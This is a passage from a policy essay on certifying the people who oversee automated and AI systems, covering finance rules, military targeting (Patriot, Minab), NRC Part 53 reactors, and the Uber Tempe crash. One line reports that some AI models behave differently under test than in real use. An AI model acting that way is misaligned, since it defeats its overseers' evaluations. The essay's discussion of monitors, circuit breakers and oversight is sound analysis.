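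Few cases could mean that the threat of punishment works or that managers have little to fear, and the regime's other results don't show which. In 2025 the FCA reviewed the controls at firms that trade with their own money. Grant Thornton's *Firms urged to act as FCA review reveals shortfalls* reports both weaknesses and good practice, such as market surveillance adapted to a firm's own trading. The firms with weaknesses had presumably certified the people in charge of their algorithms, but nobody knows how those firms would have performed without certification.

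The government is now preparing to abolish the certificates. From 10 July 2026, a modest first round of changes let firms stop certifying one person several times for overlapping jobs, which cut the number of certified roles by an estimated 15%, according to National Law Review's *Streamlining Senior Manager Accountability* (2026). On 22 October, the regulators proposed removing certification altogether. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) gives the FCA's estimate that the proposals would save firms £229.9 million a year. That is at most about £1,650 for each certified person.

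Under the proposals described in National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026), firms would still have to employ competent and honest staff, but would check them on appointment and when there was a reason to, instead of every year. The PRA would still require staff in the former certified jobs to be of good repute and integrity. Senior managers would remain accountable by name, though firms could fill some posts by notifying the regulator instead of seeking approval. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* fear that this will let unsuitable people in. The consultation closes on 22 January 2027, and the changes also depend on a bill before Parliament. The certificates remain compulsory until the changes take effect.

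If the proposals go through, British rules for people who approve trading algorithms will be much like Article 26, in that the firm must choose a competent person but that person needs no certificate. The FCA reasonably argues that the yearly check adds little, because the firms that carry it out must already employ competent people. Losing the compulsory references may matter more, because someone who left one firm after approving a series of reckless releases could more easily take the same job at another.

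### Named roles in the armed forces

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war. The armed services must provide and periodically review training and procedures that teach operators and commanders what a system can do and where its limits lie in realistic conditions. The services run this training themselves, and the directive provides for no licence or outside examiner.

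The directive requires senior officials to review a proposed autonomous weapon unless it qualifies for an exemption. One exemption covers systems that defend a base or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks while an operator supervises. The operators of these systems have the least time to exercise judgement. The directive does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, although many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the last revision, points out that the phrase doesn't appear in the directive.

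The January 2023 version appears to be still in force. The Congressional Research Service (2026) listed it as the latest in March. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September without any public sign of a new version. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had warned the Pentagon about the risks of a hurried revision and asked how it would protect troops if the new text shortened testing or limited human judgement.

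Under the same memorandum, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), agencies must ensure that no company or other body can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify AI that American forces depend on. There are good reasons not to let a supplier switch off a weapon during a battle, but the rule also means that the engineers most likely to recognise a fault will need someone else's permission to act on it.

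Other Pentagon documents suggest that the operator's role will shrink. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 but did not publish. The doctrine describes a future shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them and a human monitors. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which can be true for now even if the doctrine's shift comes later. However, training someone to initiate an attack is different from training them to notice that a machine is about to initiate a wrong one.

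The UK names officials who are further from the use of weapons. The Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI, *JSP 936 Part 1* (November 2024), directs defence organisations to identify the AI they use or are developing, assign roles and responsibilities, and consult a Responsible AI Senior Officer about how to follow the policy. Every major organisation in the ministry has appointed one of these officers to oversee compliance with the ministry's ethical principles, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* (2025).

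This is systemic and compliance oversight, in Gaube and colleagues' terms. A Responsible AI Senior Officer might stop a badly tested targeting tool from reaching a unit, but won't be there when a crew uses it. The appointments show that the ministry has filled its posts, but the Pentagon has not filled all of its own. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises an October report from the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's watchdog. The Pentagon division that helps manage education on responsible AI could hire ten people from 2023, but had filled only three posts by February 2026. The watchdog also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, and three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.

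### The Patriot crews of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can fire at them automatically. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The system had reported a ballistic missile.

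The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss, published in May 2004, found that the Patriot crew were fully trained but had practised on generic threats, not the ones they would face in Iraq. They had been taught to react quickly and trust the system, but not to identify false alarms. They had about a minute to decide, and the equipment that would have put them in proper contact with their headquarters was still in transit from the United States. The aircraft's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably failed.

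The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and published a summary in January 2005. It found that the system's operating procedures were largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so a crew was far more likely to have a friendly aircraft on its screen than a missile. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training.

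John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on the Patriot missile system for decades, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that automation had changed the operators' job from operating a weapon to supervising one, but that the army had not redesigned their role or training to match. They practised routine drills, which build speed, when they needed the expertise to recognise an unusual situation and question what the computer reported. Hawley wanted the army to rethink crews' roles and train them to a much higher standard. He doubted that merely keeping a human in the loop would achieve much.

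The F/A-18 case also involved a badly defined role, because nobody had settled in advance whether making the launchers ready or ordering them to fire counted as the decision to shoot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), headquarters told the battery to make its launchers ready but did not order it to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so making the launchers ready was enough to launch the missiles.

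Licensed operators at Three Mile Island overrode a safety system that was working correctly, while the Patriot crews accepted a classification that was wrong. Both did roughly what their training had prepared them to do, so a certificate based on that training would not have prevented either accident. Making the officer in charge personally responsible would not have helped much. The officer could hold fire but lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, because the screen showed a missile and there was little time to check.

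Finance is a poor model for air defence. Knight's staff had 45 minutes, they could have disconnected the system at any point, and the firm could count its losses afterwards. A trading firm can also make stopping the default whenever something looks odd, because a missed trade seldom costs much, but if an air-defence crew holds fire and the missile is real, the crew and the people they are protecting may die. The British idea of making someone answer for the release of an algorithm still applies to air defence. The people who chose the Patriot's classification rules and the officers who put batteries into automatic mode had weeks or years to think about friendly aircraft, so they had more control over the result than the crew did in that minute.

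### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The article relies on anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

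The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, and the main American intelligence database still listed it as a military site. Satellite images showed walls separating it from the compound by 2017 and play markings by 2018. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the database that targeting staff used.

Staff at Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, entered the site into the Maven Smart System with its old classification. This Palantir software combines more than 150 data sources and uses AI to help plan operations. The site emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing target lists used to take hours, and Maven reduced much of the work to minutes. The government wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets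 in the first 24 hours.

The public accounts don't identify who approved this target. Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of Central Command, has said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) adds that no available reporting shows an AI system deciding by itself to attack the school. The officials told the Los Angeles Times that the strike resulted from many small decisions. American targeting normally passes through analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, so several people should have had a chance to stop the strike.

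Each of those involved may have thought the check was someone else's job. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials could not explain why. A Palantir spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with the contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from what the contract specifies.

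Palantir's denial may well be correct in the narrow sense that a program never meant to check the age of its data hasn't malfunctioned when it doesn't. But someone needed to tell the staff who relied on the program that it didn't make this check, and someone needed to be responsible for confirming that a target was still what the database listed it as. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and it has already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work.

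The Pentagon had teams that might have caught the error. They mapped civilian sites near proposed targets and suggested less dangerous ways to strike. Their reviews had become routine but were never compulsory. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of these teams, and Central Command's shrank from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve them. A review might not have identified the school. But a role that exists only by custom is easy to remove, and a written rule requiring the team's signature before any strike would at least have forced someone to waive it openly.

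Directive 3000.09 probably offered little protection, because it governs weapons, and Maven recommends targets for people to approve. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes treating the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system. The directive's requirements on training and human judgement could then apply to the staff who choose targets. They would also need time to use that judgement. The speed of an incoming missile left the Patriot crew a minute, but the school was a fixed building that posed no threat, and the hurry came from the first day's timetable.

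UN investigators concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. They said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence". The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon says its investigation is still open, though the officials described it as all but complete for several months. The Pentagon had not released its findings when the Los Angeles Times published its account on 21 September, nearly seven months after the strike. The SEC's order on Knight and the British report on the Tornado each took about 14 months, so the wait is not unusually long. But until the findings appear, nobody outside the government can tell whether the people who approved the target had the training, the information or the time to reject it.

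## The case for making safety depend less on the operator

The Patriot crews had about a minute to work out that their system had misidentified an aircraft, and certification could not have given them more time. Some engineers and regulators conclude that the best protection is a system that stays safe even if the person in charge does nothing. People would still supervise it, but they would need less certification because less would depend on them.

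One argument for making safety depend less on the operator is that nobody has to stay alert. Some new reactor designs, for example, cool the core by relying on the fact that hot water rises, which happens whether or not anyone is watching.

The NRC has written the idea into 10 CFR Part 53, its new regulatory framework for advanced reactors. The framework took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), the industry's trade association. Companies may choose it over the older framework, in which Part 55 requires every operator to hold a personal licence.

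### Reactors that need their operators and reactors that don't

When the NRC approves a plant under Part 53, it also decides whether the plant's safety depends on its operators. If safety does depend on them, the plant is an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility" and its operators need individual licences. If not, the plant is a "self-reliant-mitigation facility" and can use "generally licensed reactor operators", whom the company trains and examines itself.

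eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) gives the five criteria for a self-reliant plant in section 53.800. They refer to "credited" human actions, meaning those that the safety analysis counts on. In plain terms:

1. The plant meets the NRC's safety limits without any credited human action to deal with an accident.
2. A systematic risk assessment shows that the plant copes acceptably with the events analysed, again without human action.
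3. The designers' division of work between people, automation and physical features leaves no safety function dependent on a credited human action.
4. The plant's response relies only on features that credible human errors can't disable and that need no manual operation when equipment fails.
5. The plant has adequate defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection, without any important human action.

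The fourth criterion is probably the hardest to meet, because the plant has to withstand its operators' mistakes as well as their absence. Unit 2 at Three Mile Island would not have met it, since its operators were able to cut back the emergency pumps.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, suggested that a design should qualify if it needed no human help for a set period, such as 72 hours. The NRC (2026) rejected this in its replies to public comments, because the plant has to reach a defined end state without credited human action, however long that takes. The agency relaxed the fifth criterion, whose original wording seemed to require every layer of protection to work without people. Operators may now contribute to some layers, provided that the plant doesn't need them to.

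### What the operators still have to do

Operators at a self-reliant plant have many duties. Section 53.805 requires them to be able to interpret plant data, evaluate emergency conditions, start a shutdown, and direct operations and maintenance staff. They must also keep the plant within its technical limits, control maintenance and changes to equipment, comply with limits on radioactive releases, carry out their part of the emergency plan, and notify the authorities when necessary.

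Section 53.730, reproduced by CustomsMobile (2026), also requires a design that lets these operators shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they are working. The company must have enough of them to monitor its fuelled reactors continually. It must also have an engineer or someone with similar qualifications available, on or off site, for situations that the procedures and training don't cover.

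The general licence is an unusual document, or rather there is no document. Under section 53.810, the regulation itself grants the licence to anyone employed in a post that may involve the controls, provided that they observe its restrictions. Nobody applies for it, and the company sends the NRC a list of names once a year. The two kinds of operator compare as follows:

| | Individually licensed operator | Generally licensed operator |
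|---|---|---|
| Who grants permission | The NRC, after an application | The regulation, once the company has trained, examined and employed the person |
| First examination | The company can run and mark it, but the NRC approves each one beforehand | The company runs it under a programme that the NRC has approved |
| Re-examination | At least every 24 months | At an interval that the company proposes and the NRC approves |
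| Medical standard | Yes | None, though drug and alcohol rules apply |
| Can simulator time count towards staying proficient? | No | Yes |
| Expiry | Six years, unless renewed | When the person leaves the post |

A generally licensed operator who fails a re-examination must stop work until they have retrained and passed. The NRC can suspend the general licence for one person for reasons such as breaking the rules or endangering the plant. The licence covers only the plants where the person works, and under section 53.820 it lapses once they no longer have a job that may involve the controls.

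The New York State Energy Research and Development Authority objected to all this. It wanted these operators to hold the same kind of licence as other operators and meet similar medical standards. The NRC replied that they do hold a licence, though it doesn't issue them individually, and that they don't need to meet the medical standard because they have no role in the plant's safety functions. The first point is true mainly on paper, since a licence that nobody applies for is closer to an employer's certificate that a regulator supervises. The second is stronger, provided that the NRC has classified the plant correctly.

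Companies have a financial reason to seek the classification. The NRC estimated that a plant with generally licensed operators would save about $2 million, and it expects many designs to qualify. It has also proposed a rule for microreactors, Part 57, that would permit remote or autonomous operation. Power Magazine reports that this could let one licensed operator oversee a whole fleet. No plant has an operating record under Part 53 yet, so the case for the new class of operator rests on analysis.

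### Matching certification to the harm that remains

The principle behind Part 53 is that certification should be stricter the more harm an operator's failure could still cause. To apply it, a regulator would first work out what happens if the operator does nothing, and then what happens if the operator does something plausible but wrong. The worse result would determine how much certification the job needs.

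A system's level of automation is a poor guide to whether its safety depends on the operator. Replying to a commenter who thought the rules neglected automation, the NRC wrote that what matters is whether the plant relies on the operator for safe operation, not how autonomous it is. A highly automated plant still relies on its crew even if it needs them only once in 20 years.

The driverless car that passed a school bus in Austin shows why both suppositions matter. The car would presumably have stayed where it was if nobody had answered its question, but a remote assistant's wrong answer sent it past the bus. Under this rule, Waymo could require more of its remote assistants, or it could reduce the harm that a wrong answer can do, for example by keeping the car stopped until its own sensors show that the bus's lights are off. Keeping the car stopped would sometimes block the road, as happened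 during San Francisco's power cut.

The rule is less convenient when applied to the bleed detector iScreen. If the neuroradiologist ignores its text message, the scan stays in the queue and is read later, so the harm is a delay. But if a radiologist skims an unflagged scan and misses a bleed, there may be no other check to catch it. Radiologists therefore need their full qualification even if the software becomes much more accurate, unless the hospital adds another check.

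### Could an AI system pass the same test?

Reactor designers can make a strong claim about what happens if no one acts because they understand the physics well. They can calculate how much heat the fuel will give off an hour or a week after shutdown, and whether the surrounding air or water can carry it away. They can still overlook a possible accident, but the fuel contains a known amount of material and its heat output falls predictably.

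The developer of an AI system usually has test results instead. These give average performance on the cases tested and don't show how bad the worst error could be. Retraining can also change which cases the system gets wrong. Under Part 53, the company must ensure that its design continues to meet the five criteria. An equivalent rule for AI would mean repeating much of the analysis after each significant update. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, noted in a June speech that some models behave differently under test than in real use, so the test results themselves may mislead.

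The NRC has been cautious about software too. One commenter asked it to name "digital software/controls" among the ways to satisfy the fourth criterion, alongside physical characteristics and engineered protections against human failure. The agency refused, saying the criterion is meant to ensure highly robust protection. In another reply, it left applicants free to meet the criteria through automation, so designers can still rely on software, but they would need a strong case for it.

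An AI model by itself seems unlikely to pass such a test at present, but a system that contains one might pass if simpler parts limit what the model can do. For example, a trading firm could cap the total value of an algorithm's orders with a separate program that takes no instructions from the algorithm. Such a cap would probably have prevented most of Knight Capital's losses. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that some members of an expert group suggested predefined circuit breakers for certain higher-risk uses of AI.

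Using a second AI system to check the first provides only limited reassurance. Members of the same group warned that failures can be correlated within and between firms, even when the underlying models differ. Defence in depth depends on independent layers, and two models trained on similar data may well miss the same bleed.

Limits also need a safe state to fall back on, which air defence often lacks. In medicine, neither treating nor waiting is always safe. In both fields, better engineering can leave fewer errors for people to catch, but safety still depends partly on those people.

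### Financial regulators and the human in the loop

Some financial regulators have also begun to doubt that a person can check every decision. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, thought retaining overall accountability was more important.

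In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) made a similar argument about AI agents that trade or make payments. She said that relying on a human in the loop for all their actions was "unlikely to be realistic" and that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks might be needed. She also raised the possibility of kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI caused a meltdown. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described the speech as a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient.

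At roundtables in late 2025, participants from banks and insurers said that AI agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop, according to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026). Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails. Firms have an interest in relying less on human reviewers, who are expensive and slow, but they may still be right that a reviewer can do little in a fraction of a second.

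Most firms haven't reached that point. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises a survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The FCA still wants human oversight and senior managers who are personally responsible for AI systems. It also plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses, which could eventually provide some of the missing evidence on rare failures.

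The financial regulators' argument resembles the NRC's but rests on a different premise. The NRC reduces individual licensing after a company has shown that the plant is safe without its operators. Breeden argues that people can't keep up with the agents. That is a good reason not to count on human review, but it doesn't show that the agents are safe without it. Naming an accountable executive doesn't show that either, though it gives the executive a reason to find out whether the agents are safe.

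### Certifying the organisation

A company can seek outside certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. This system certification covers the company's "AI management system", meaning its policies, processes and records for developing or using AI.

An auditor checks that the organisation has assigned roles, assessed the risks of its AI and its effects on people, and decided what competence its staff need. The organisation must keep evidence of that competence, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit each year. The organisation chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a buyer needs to check that it includes the product they are buying.

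The standard suits what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. A certified hospital should have somebody who collects reports of missed bleeds and a procedure for acting on them. But the auditor doesn't find out how many bleeds the software misses or test whether a particular radiologist would notice a missed bleed, and the standard sets no pass mark for either.

An organisation's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is a weak reason to require less of its overseers. Certifying an organisation under the standard is a bit like approving a nuclear company's training and safety programmes without deciding whether its reactor needs an operator. The NRC does both, and its finding about the reactor justifies the lighter licence.

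### Bainbridge's objection

The best-known objection to relying less on operators comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She pointed out that designers who try to remove operators because they see them as unreliable still leave them the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. These tend to include the hardest ones, such as taking over when something unexpected goes wrong.

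Automation also makes those tasks harder. Operators who seldom control a process by hand lose the skill, and they have less chance to build the knowledge needed to diagnose an unusual fault. They can't make up for this by watching, because even a motivated person can't pay proper attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Bainbridge observed that the operators of early automated plants were relying on skills they had learned under manual control, which their successors wouldn't have. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

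This seems to contradict Part 53, which reduces the requirements on operators as plants become better able to stay safe without them. But rarely needing an operator is different from never needing one. Bainbridge's argument applies fully to a plant that depends on its operators once in 20 years, and Part 53 keeps individual licences and regular examinations for those operators. At a plant that can stay safe without its operators, an unpractised operator should be unable to cause a serious accident by freezing or pressing the wrong button. The NRC also kept the simulator requirement for these plants, although one commenter called it overly burdensome for people with no safety function.

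The reply is only as good as the analysis of the plant. If the designers missed something, the people who face it will have practiced little, and on a schedule their employer proposed. The engineer on call offers some protection, but only a little if events move quickly.

The analysis is much less complete for most AI systems than for a reactor, so Bainbridge's objection is harder to answer. Many tools seldom need correction but still depend on their overseers when they fail. Cutting those overseers' training because corrections have become rare would be a mistake. A hospital that required less of its radiologists because iScreen had improved would first have to show what else would catch the bleeds the software missed.

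## The case that certified overseers take blame without control

Bainbridge wanted better training for operators who rarely have to step in. Other critics doubt that training can make people reliable overseers at all. They worry that if the job is close to impossible, certification won't make anyone able to do it but will identify someone to blame after an accident.

### Green's argument

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person judging a particular output when it appears, which Gaube and colleagues call real-time oversight. His argument has three steps.

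Green first argues that people often can't do what these policies expect. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, and an agency can avoid those restrictions by having somebody click "approve". Another 14 rely on officials' freedom to override the algorithm, but he cites evidence that officials often use it badly. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were, and American judges have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants. The remaining seven documents call for "meaningful" human involvement but don't define it. Among other things, they expect overseers to understand the system, yet in some studies explanations made people trust wrong outputs more.

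Green then argues that even a safeguard that doesn't work can change behaviour, because it makes a doubtful system look safe enough to adopt. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green points out that there is no reason to use the scores if they can't change a sentence. If they can, the court needed to decide whether they were good enough, and relying on judges' discretion let it avoid that question.

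In the last step, responsibility moves from the people who chose the system to those who use it. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The software's vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigation was poor, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they put such a tool into use.

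Green also argues that even perfect overseers would do harm, because catching errors would make it harder to object to tools that are unjust even when accurate. This depends on his view that some tools, such as police facial recognition, are unjust in themselves. Readers who reject that view can still accept the three steps.

The first step is easy to overstate, because Green's evidence supports the claim that overseers often can't catch an algorithm's errors better than the claim that they never can. Green says that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff do, and then ask the same staff to check them. A less accurate checker can still help if it makes different mistakes. At Northwell Health, radiologists and software each found aneurysms that the other had missed. Green also cites a study of child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many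 of their algorithm's errors, and he calls the limits of better design an open empirical question.

### Review before adoption

Green would have governments assume that human oversight doesn't work until an agency shows that it does. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, the agency would have to justify it in writing, starting with whether the use is acceptable at all. It would then consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

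| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide, unless research shows that the algorithm helps them | People decide alone |
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm mostly decides | People decide, unless research shows that the algorithm helps them |

If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency would have to test them together, first with volunteers in a laboratory and then with the staff who would do the job. It would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the system before anyone used it. Green's model at the local level is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

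Under Green's process, a benefits office would have to test its fraud software with its own caseworkers and show that they caught enough of its mistakes. The EU's fundamental rights assessment only requires the office to describe its oversight. Green's process would be slow, and a council could hardly vote again every time a vendor retrained its model. But before anything went wrong, it would at least put on record the names of the people who chose the system.

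### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people hold an operator responsible who had only limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

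Elish's examples include Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. The plane's speed sensors iced over, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. She argues that the attention to their mistakes obscured automation's part in leaving them unprepared to fly by hand.

A moral crumple zone can form without anyone planning it, because the operator is usually the last person who could have acted, and a missed action is easier to picture than a design decision made two years earlier. Operators can still be at fault, though. Whether the concept applies depends on how much control the operator actually had, which is hard to determine in the best-known case.

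### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator in the driver's seat had to watch the road and the software, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, record unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency.

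Uber had trained her for at least three weeks. The course covered the software's limits and included practice on a closed track where motorised dummies stood in for pedestrians, some crossing outside crosswalks. Trainees had to pass a written test and a driving test, then work alongside a mentor. She had since completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Uber had never reprimanded her, and had rewarded her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

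The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, so it classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions and so could not predict where she was going. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact.

The operator was looking down. Her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she had looked towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked up roughly a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could have prevented the crash.

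In the terms that Sterz and colleagues use, the operator had causal power, since the brake worked, and good epistemic access, since nothing blocked her view. Her case therefore fits Elish's description less neatly than it first appears. What she lacked was attention, partly by her own choice. But the NTSB also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning poor monitoring of a system that seldom fails, and Uber controlled almost everything else that might have saved Herzberg:

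| Safeguard | What had happened to it | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's own automatic braking | Switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. | Uber, with Volvo's cooperation |
| Emergency braking by Uber's software | Suppressed for one second to avoid false alarms, then not used because it could no longer prevent the crash | Uber's engineers |
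| A second person in the car | Removed in autumn 2017 | Uber's managers |
| Video of the operator | Recorded, but supervisors rarely watched it | Uber's supervisors |
| Approval of the test programme by the state | Arizona had no application process | Arizona |

The second person had sat in the passenger seat and recorded events on a laptop. Uber gave that task to the driver once it had a simpler tablet, and said the change let it run more test cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB concluded that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed someone who could have spotted a hazard or reminded her of her job.

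The board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which the board traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing the road with drugs in her blood that can impair judgement.

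In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminally charging Uber. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin reports that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family and thinks the driver became a "liability sponge" for the design's failures. That is a fair description of the criminal case, but the NTSB investigation criticised Uber at length. Federal law bars anyone from using an NTSB accident report in a lawsuit for damages, so the board's criticism has limited legal force.

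### Would a stricter licence have saved her?

A harder examination probably wouldn't have prevented the crash. The NTSB found that the operator's licence, her experience and her knowledge of the system were not factors. She had practised for almost exactly this situation and would presumably have passed another test on it the week before the crash.

A check of her driving record might have kept the operator in the Herzberg crash out of the job. She had two speeding violations in the two years before Uber hired her, and California now allows its test drivers only one violation point. But the person hired instead would have had the same dull task, alone and at night. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its rule on phones, even though it seldom checked. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. A personal licence would have helped by letting a regulator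 keep the dismissed operators from doing the same job elsewhere, but the operator in the Herzberg crash had not been caught.

The rules that come with a licence could have done more, because a regulator can require two people in the car, limit their hours, and require someone to watch the video. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

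Pennsylvania's 2018 guidance shows how certification can get in the way of such measures. For tests above 25 mph, the state asked for either a second person in the car or a single operator with enhanced training. The NTSB reported that every company testing there used two people anyway, but the guidance let companies substitute training for a second person, which seems unwise after the Tempe crash.

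### How a certificate can be used against its holder

A certificate can also make its holder's legal position worse. Under Arizona law, criminal negligence means failing to notice a serious and unjustifiable risk, where the failure is a gross departure from reasonable care. Recklessness, which endangerment requires, means being aware of such a risk and consciously disregarding it. A prosecutor can use a certificate for training on automation bias as evidence of that awareness. An overseer who has taken the course, passed the test and perhaps signed a statement will find it difficult to argue that they didn't know their attention might drift.

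An operator can understand automation bias and still be unable to prevent it. A night-shift radiologist who can explain it perfectly may still skim the fortieth scan the AI didn't flag. The certificate records that the radiologist understands the bias, and a jury may take it as proof that the radiologist could have done better.

The hospital, meanwhile, can use the same certificate to show that it chose a competent person. If certificates reliably protect employers this way, employers will have a reason to buy them whether or not they improve oversight.

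Training records can also count against the employer. Uber taught its operators to expect people to cross outside crosswalks, while its software did not account for this. The training therefore shows that the company knew about the hazard. Whether such evidence hurts the operator or the company depends largely on whom prosecutors and lawyers decide to pursue.

### Designing for overseers who fail

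Some scholars accept much of this evidence but still want human overseers. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the legal scholar Johann Laux argues that institutions should be designed on the assumption that overseers will fail, through incompetence or bad incentives. Democracies already treat officials this way by limiting terms of office, dividing decisions among several people and letting courts review the results.

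Laux distinguishes oversight in which a human must take part in the decision from oversight in which a human corrects what the machine has done. A caseworker who must sign before a benefit stops is an example of the first kind, and the Uber operator is an example of the second. The two kinds can need different remedies. A benefits office could require written reasons, have two caseworkers decide separately and move them to other work after a year. None of these measures would fit into the two to four seconds available to the operator in Tempe, who needed a working automatic brake as backup.

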